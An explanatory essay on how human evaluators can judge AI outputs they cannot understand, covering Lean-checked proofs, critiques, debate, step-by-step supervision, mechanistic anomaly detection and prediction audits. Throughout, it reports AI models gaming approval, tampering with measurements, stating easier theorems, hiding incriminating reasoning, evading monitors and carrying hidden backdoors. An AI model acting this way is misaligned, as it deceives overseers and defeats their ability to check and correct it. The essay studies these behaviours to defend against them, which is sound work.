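The code evaluator's rule is harder to fault because it was once accurate. Before the AI learned to explain everything clearly, 90% of the programs with clear explanations handled rare inputs. Afterwards, only half did. Suppose a rare input turns up once in 10,000 runs and each program has run 1,000 times. A faulty program then has about a 10% chance of having failed. Among 50 approved programs, the evaluator would expect an average of about 0.5 failures before the change and between two and three after it. The evaluator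 could easily attribute the extra failures to bad luck and keep approving clear explanations, which trains the AI to keep writing them.

An evaluator who knew how training had changed the AI could correct the rule without waiting for failures. Lang and colleagues show that if an evaluator knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences, the AI's behaviour looks, on average, as good as it is. They call this case unrealistic, but partial knowledge would help too. If the code evaluator learns that the AI now explains faulty programs as clearly as sound ones, they should stop treating a clear explanation as evidence that a program works.

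## Can an evaluator have good reasons to approve what they do not understand?

An evaluator who can't tell why an action is good may still know something about where it came from. Similarly, a patient who can't judge a drug's chemistry may know that it passed a large trial. If it did, and the trial included people like the patient, that is a good reason to take the drug. The evaluator can also get help judging the action itself, such as a list of objections or a view of the AI's reasoning.

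### Two ways to trust a smarter agent

In the 2021 exchange, Kosoy treated running an AI as an ordinary decision. A rational person runs it if, given their own beliefs, they expect to do better with it than without it. It is less obvious how anyone could form that expectation about an agent smarter than themselves, and Kosoy considered two models of the user.

In the simpler model, the user is bad at finding solutions but can judge them well, so they can leave the search to the AI and check what it finds. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, finding a solution is inherently harder than checking one (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

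This model fails when people also judge badly, as the chess player did with the bishop move. Kosoy also objected that it conflicts with one way an AI can try to learn what people want, which is to assume that they choose actions that serve their goals. That assumption treats people as good at finding such actions, so the AI can't also assume that they search badly.

Kosoy therefore preferred to assume that the user both judges and searches well, but lacks some of the AI's observations and options. The missing observation may be the result of a calculation. For example, a chess player knows the rules, which determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but could never work through all their consequences. An AI connected to a powerful outside computer would have this kind of information. Kosoy thought a full theory would need to let the user be unsure of the computer's answers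 without putting exact odds on them.

In Kosoy's example, a player learns that a move came from an exhaustive search. The search follows every legal continuation to the end of the game and marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, assuming that both sides always choose their best move. If it marks a move as winning, the opponent has no refutation, because the search has already tried every reply. The player therefore has an excellent reason to approve the move, but may have no idea how the move works.

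Programmers have searched chess this way for positions with up to seven pieces, though no computer can search the whole game. Some of the forced wins last for hundreds of moves. A player can sensibly trust the first move of such a win without being able to explain the rest.

### Reliable at what?

Kosoy's example resembles a view in epistemology called reliabilism. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to be able to explain the process. Most people who read the time from a clock couldn't say how the clock works, but their belief about the time is no less justified.

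Reliabilism has a difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind a belief can be described in several ways, and it may be reliable under one description but not another. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock is consulting a clock, which is usually reliable, but also consulting a stopped clock, which isn't. Evaluators face a practical version of this problem. An engine may be reliable over all its games but poor in the type of position now on the board. The code evaluator who trusted clear explanations was using a reliable sign until training taught the AI to explain faulty programs just as clearly. So the evaluator needs a track record of the current version of the AI on cases like the present one.

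A process may reliably produce something the evaluator doesn't want. An exhaustive search for the quickest way to lose a game would be as thorough as a search for a win. Similarly, training on approval fairly reliably produces actions that evaluators approve, but these may not be the actions they want.

The player also needs a reason to believe that the process took place. If an AI would describe any move it proposed as the result of exhaustive search, that description gives the player no reason to approve.

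A player who approves a move because an engine proposed it has a good reason if the engine is reliable and is pursuing the player's goal. But the player's approval then no longer protects anyone against the engine's mistakes. Approval based on the process that produced an action can justify using an AI, but a second check on the AI has to examine something other than that process.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

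Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, or know how the AI found it. Unlike a good track record, the check applies to the particular proof.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a language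 that lets a computer check proofs, so mathematicians had a strong reason to accept the result even if they couldn't follow the argument.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that when an AI turns a written proof into Lean code, a successful check establishes the theorem as stated in the code, but doesn't establish that the written proof is correct. Their simplest example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They supplied a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserted that neither factor could be negative. At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the supposed factorisation equals −1.

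They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean. It instead wrote a correct proof using the true factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written argument would correctly believe the theorem but misunderstand why it is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the written paper bounds a function and its derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct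 proofs.

A reader who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean version of the proof, after checking that its final statement expresses the right question. Anyone who wants to reuse an estimate from the written paper still needs to check that estimate separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in every case. This worst-case result rules out a method that always works, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

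### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger collection of mathematics from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Some manuscripts have no Lean proof, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these could contain errors.

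Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. For the earlier release described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had put all ten arguments into Lean.

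OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a sign error that invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in part to repair proofs and correct statements. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

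The number of attempts matters for the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Suppose, for illustration, that the model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it can't solve. With about 3,600 such problems, it would write about 36 wrong proofs, nearly a tenth of the 372 families. The published share of errors could therefore be about ten times the model's rate of convincing but wrong proofs on problems it can't solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers estimate this effect.

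Lean is much less vulnerable to repeated attempts than a human reader is. A person reading 4,000 proofs will sometimes accept a bad one, and more bad proofs will get through if more are submitted. Lean rejects every proof with a gap in its logic, however persuasive it is. Its main limitation is that it can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. An AI rewarded for every theorem that Lean accepts could therefore learn to state theorems that are easier to prove.

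Few of the actions people want from AI can be specified precisely enough to prove that they are correct. Nobody could write such a specification for a plan to reorganise a hospital. A programmer could prove that a function returns the correct date in every leap year, which would cover one of the rare inputs that the code evaluator failed to test. But the proof would not cover empty files unless somebody had thought to specify what should happen to them.

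### Showing the evaluator what they missed

Where no such check exists, developers can try to help the evaluator understand the action better. For example, they can have another AI write a critique listing the proposed action's supposed faults. The evaluator then looks at the action and the critique together and decides which faults are real.

Good critiques are useful because checking a fault is often easier than finding it. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for differences between a passage of the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. After about three and a half minutes, it reported the discrepancy between four and five derivatives and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code. The researchers could then trace the calculation themselves, so they did not have to rely on the model's verdict. But they had told the model which passage worried them, so the example doesn't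 show how often it would find such a fault without that hint.

When a critic finds no fault in an action, the evaluator needs to know how good the critic is. Suppose 10% of actions are harmful and a critic finds the fault in 80% of those, with no false alarms. If it finds no fault, the chance that the action is harmful falls from 10% to about 2%. If developers then train the AI until its actions pass this critic, the remaining harmful actions will mostly be ones that the critic can't fault, so passing will be much weaker evidence that an action is harmless.

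A true critique can also make the verdict worse. In the bishop example, a critic might correctly tell the player that the opponent will trap the bishop if it takes the pawn. The player would lose their only reason for the move and might reject it, even though it stops the attack on the king. They would then understand the position better but reach the wrong verdict. In an experiment that counted only correct verdicts, the critique would appear harmful.

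In debate, one AI defends the action, another attacks it, and the evaluator decides which has the better case. The opponent has a reason to expose the mistake about the pawn, and once it does, the defender has a reason to mention the attack on the king. The player could then approve the move for its actual merit.

This depends on the debate going far enough. A defender who can win by promising that the move gains a pawn has no need to mention the king, and an opponent who wants the player to refuse the move won't mention it either. If the opponent fails to refute the argument about the pawn, the player accepts a good move for the wrong reason. Without an opponent, a persuasive argument can mislead the evaluator, as happened when the model trained by Wen and colleagues argued for its wrong answers.

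A researcher could test whether debate improves understanding by removing the attack on the king and asking the player to judge the move again. The same test would work for critiques. Including a comparison group that saw neither a debate nor a critique would show whether the help had improved people's reasons or only their verdicts.

In step-by-step supervision, the evaluator judges each step of the AI's working instead of only the final answer. An evaluator who checked each step of the faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 would reject the factorisation, whereas one who looked only at the answer would approve the proof because the theorem is true. Training on the step-by-step verdicts would therefore discourage a kind of error that training on answers alone would reward.

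Long arguments make this harder. If a proof has 200 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a mistake that the evaluator misses, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 18%. An evaluator can also accept every step and still not see what the steps achieve together, as happens to readers of long proofs.

Judging the written steps also doesn't reveal whether they caused the answer. In another of Bastounis and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT received a correct proof and returned a Lean version with a different argument. An AI's stated reasoning is not sufficient evidence of why it acted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to.

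### Did the answer look good for the usual reason?

Researchers can instead look for evidence in the model's internal workings. In mechanistic anomaly detection, they check whether the model produced an output in its usual way or in an unusual one. They don't need to understand how the model works in either case.

In Paul Christiano's original illustration, a camera monitors a diamond in a vault. During training, the camera shows the diamond because it is there. Later, an AI might propose an action after which the camera will still show a diamond, though someone will have stolen it and tampered with the camera. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests explaining why the predicted pictures look good in cases without tampering, then testing whether that explanation applies to a new case. If it doesn't, the evaluator should be suspicious even though the pictures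 look perfect. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that without such a test, developers could inadvertently build powerful systems that tamper with measurements, because tampering may be easier than achieving the goal.

The experiment closest to the right-for-the-wrong-reasons case is in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The researchers trained models to answer correctly when a question contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The topics included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. They then trained detectors on easy questions that the model had answered properly, and tested the detectors on harder questions with new names.

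The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and an evaluator who checked only the answer could not notice the rule on those questions. Johnston and colleagues separately measured how well the detectors worked on these questions. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random case of the faulty rule as more suspicious than a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

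| Model | All questions | Faulty rule gives the same answer | Faulty rule gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

These scores come from a detector that also had unlabelled examples from the test. It worked about as well when the faulty rule gave the correct answer as when it didn't, so detection doesn't depend on the answer being wrong. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to investigate unexpectedly good outcomes.

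Overall, though, no detector worked across all models and tasks. On topics other than arithmetic, the detectors' average scores for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. An earlier version of the test used one name for each kind of behaviour, so detectors could score well by detecting the name alone. Adding more names made most of the tasks harder. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful where little is at stake, but that it needs better detectors and better tests before anyone relies on it where more is at stake.

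A more recent method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), compares how the model depends on its internal settings in different cases. The researchers start with a small set of examples that they trust the model to process normally. They make many small random changes to the settings and record how each change affects the model's performance on those examples and its confidence in its answer to a new input. If performance and confidence rise and fall together, the model is probably using the same machinery for the new input as for the trusted examples. If they move independently, something else may have produced the new answer.

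They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. In one test, a language model responded with abuse whenever a biography in the prompt identified the user as a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on the scale used for Johnston and colleagues' detectors, while four older methods based on the model's internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such methods, the new method scored 1.000 after rounding, and the best of the others scored 0.91.

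However, an evaluator would hardly need a detector to notice the abuse, so these tests are easier than the problem that matters here, which is an output that looks right. The image tests come closer, because a planted pattern can make a classifier answer "airplane", just as it would for a real airplane. The method again gave the best average protection, but on a measure where 0.5 means no benefit, its rating was 0.93 with 5% of the training images poisoned and only 0.63 with 0.1%. Part of the drop may be because a weakly planted backdoor works less often, which leaves less harm to prevent.

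The language models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues have yet to test how the method scales. It also takes more computation than methods that need a single run of the model. Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if anomalies were rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 comes from an unusual mechanism, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would flag 5,090, of which 95 would be real anomalies.

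Lyons Keenan and colleagues note a deeper limit: someone has to trust the mechanisms behind the reference examples, not only their results. For example, the 45 programs that the code evaluator correctly approved all handle rare inputs, so they would seem to make a good reference set. But if the AI wrote them by aiming for clear explanations, a detector trained on them would treat that aim as normal.

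An unusual mechanism may also be what the evaluator wants. A new treatment should keep a patient healthy in a way that no old treatment did, but the bedside monitor should still show a healthy patient because the patient is healthy. A useful detector has to raise an alarm when something other than the patient's health produces the good readings, but not when the patient is healthy for a new reason. To do this, it would have to distinguish the measurement from the thing being measured.

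Such a detector also examines the AI, not the evaluator. It would find nothing unusual when an engine proposes the bishop move to protect the king and the player approves it because of the pawn.

### Writing down the reason first

The simplest check on the player's reason doesn't require access to the engine. Before the move, the player writes down what they expect it to achieve and how. If the game goes differently, they investigate, even if the result is good.

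The prediction has to be specific enough to test. "This will improve my position" fits almost any game the player wins, whereas "the bishop takes the pawn next turn" can be proven wrong at once. If the player notices that taking the pawn would lose the bishop, although the position is still good, they ask what the move was really for. By the end of the audit, they have either found the true reason or learned that nobody knows it.

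People usually investigate failures without being told to, but they tend to leave welcome surprises alone because nothing seems to need fixing. Researchers who have been misled by their own experiments learn to distrust good news. *leogao's shortform* advises researchers to treat any shocking or surprising result of their own as 80% likely to be a bug until proven otherwise. The figure is a rule of thumb for experiments, not approved actions, but it applies to welcome results as much as to unwelcome ones.

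Audits would also show how many misjudged actions are harmful, which an error rate alone doesn't show. Suppose an evaluator misjudges 60 of 100 approved actions, audits all 60 and finds them all harmless. By a rule of thumb for events that have not occurred in a sample, probably fewer than about 5% of similar misjudged actions are harmful, or about 3% of all approved actions. This estimate requires that the auditor can recognise harm and that the audited actions resemble future ones.

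The audit would miss some mistakes. A move can win the pawn as predicted but also allow checkmate ten moves later, when it is too late for the player to learn from the surprise and save the game. The predicted result can also happen for an unexpected reason. The pawn may fall only because the opponent blundered, so the player should record the steps they expect as well as the outcome. If developers penalised the AI for surprises, it could learn to make events look as the evaluator had predicted, which is another form of tampering with the camera in the vault. It is safer to use the findings to inform people than to train the AI.

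Auditing also takes time. If a player misjudges 24 moves in a 40-move game and needs ten minutes to audit each one, the audits take four hours. The evaluator can act first and investigate afterwards when an action is reversible. Before an irreversible action, someone has to explain the mechanism, or the action has to wait.

Waiting to approve a result can mean keeping it secret. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of modern physics. The Hindustan Times reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians could not use the result or help check it for mistakes. Reading a wrong proof does little damage, so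 secrecy seems a poor precaution here. There would be a stronger case for withholding a plan that someone might carry out.

A rule against actions that nobody can explain in advance would block some good ones. It would have ruled out AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, much as training with MONA would. Medicine has usually accepted a weaker requirement. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, because they had seen it help earlier patients. They could rely on that experience because they learned within hours whether a headache had gone away, and one patient's headache is much like another's. An evaluator who must decide whether to approve a new kind of action with slow effects has no such record, and may have to refuse the action even if it is good.
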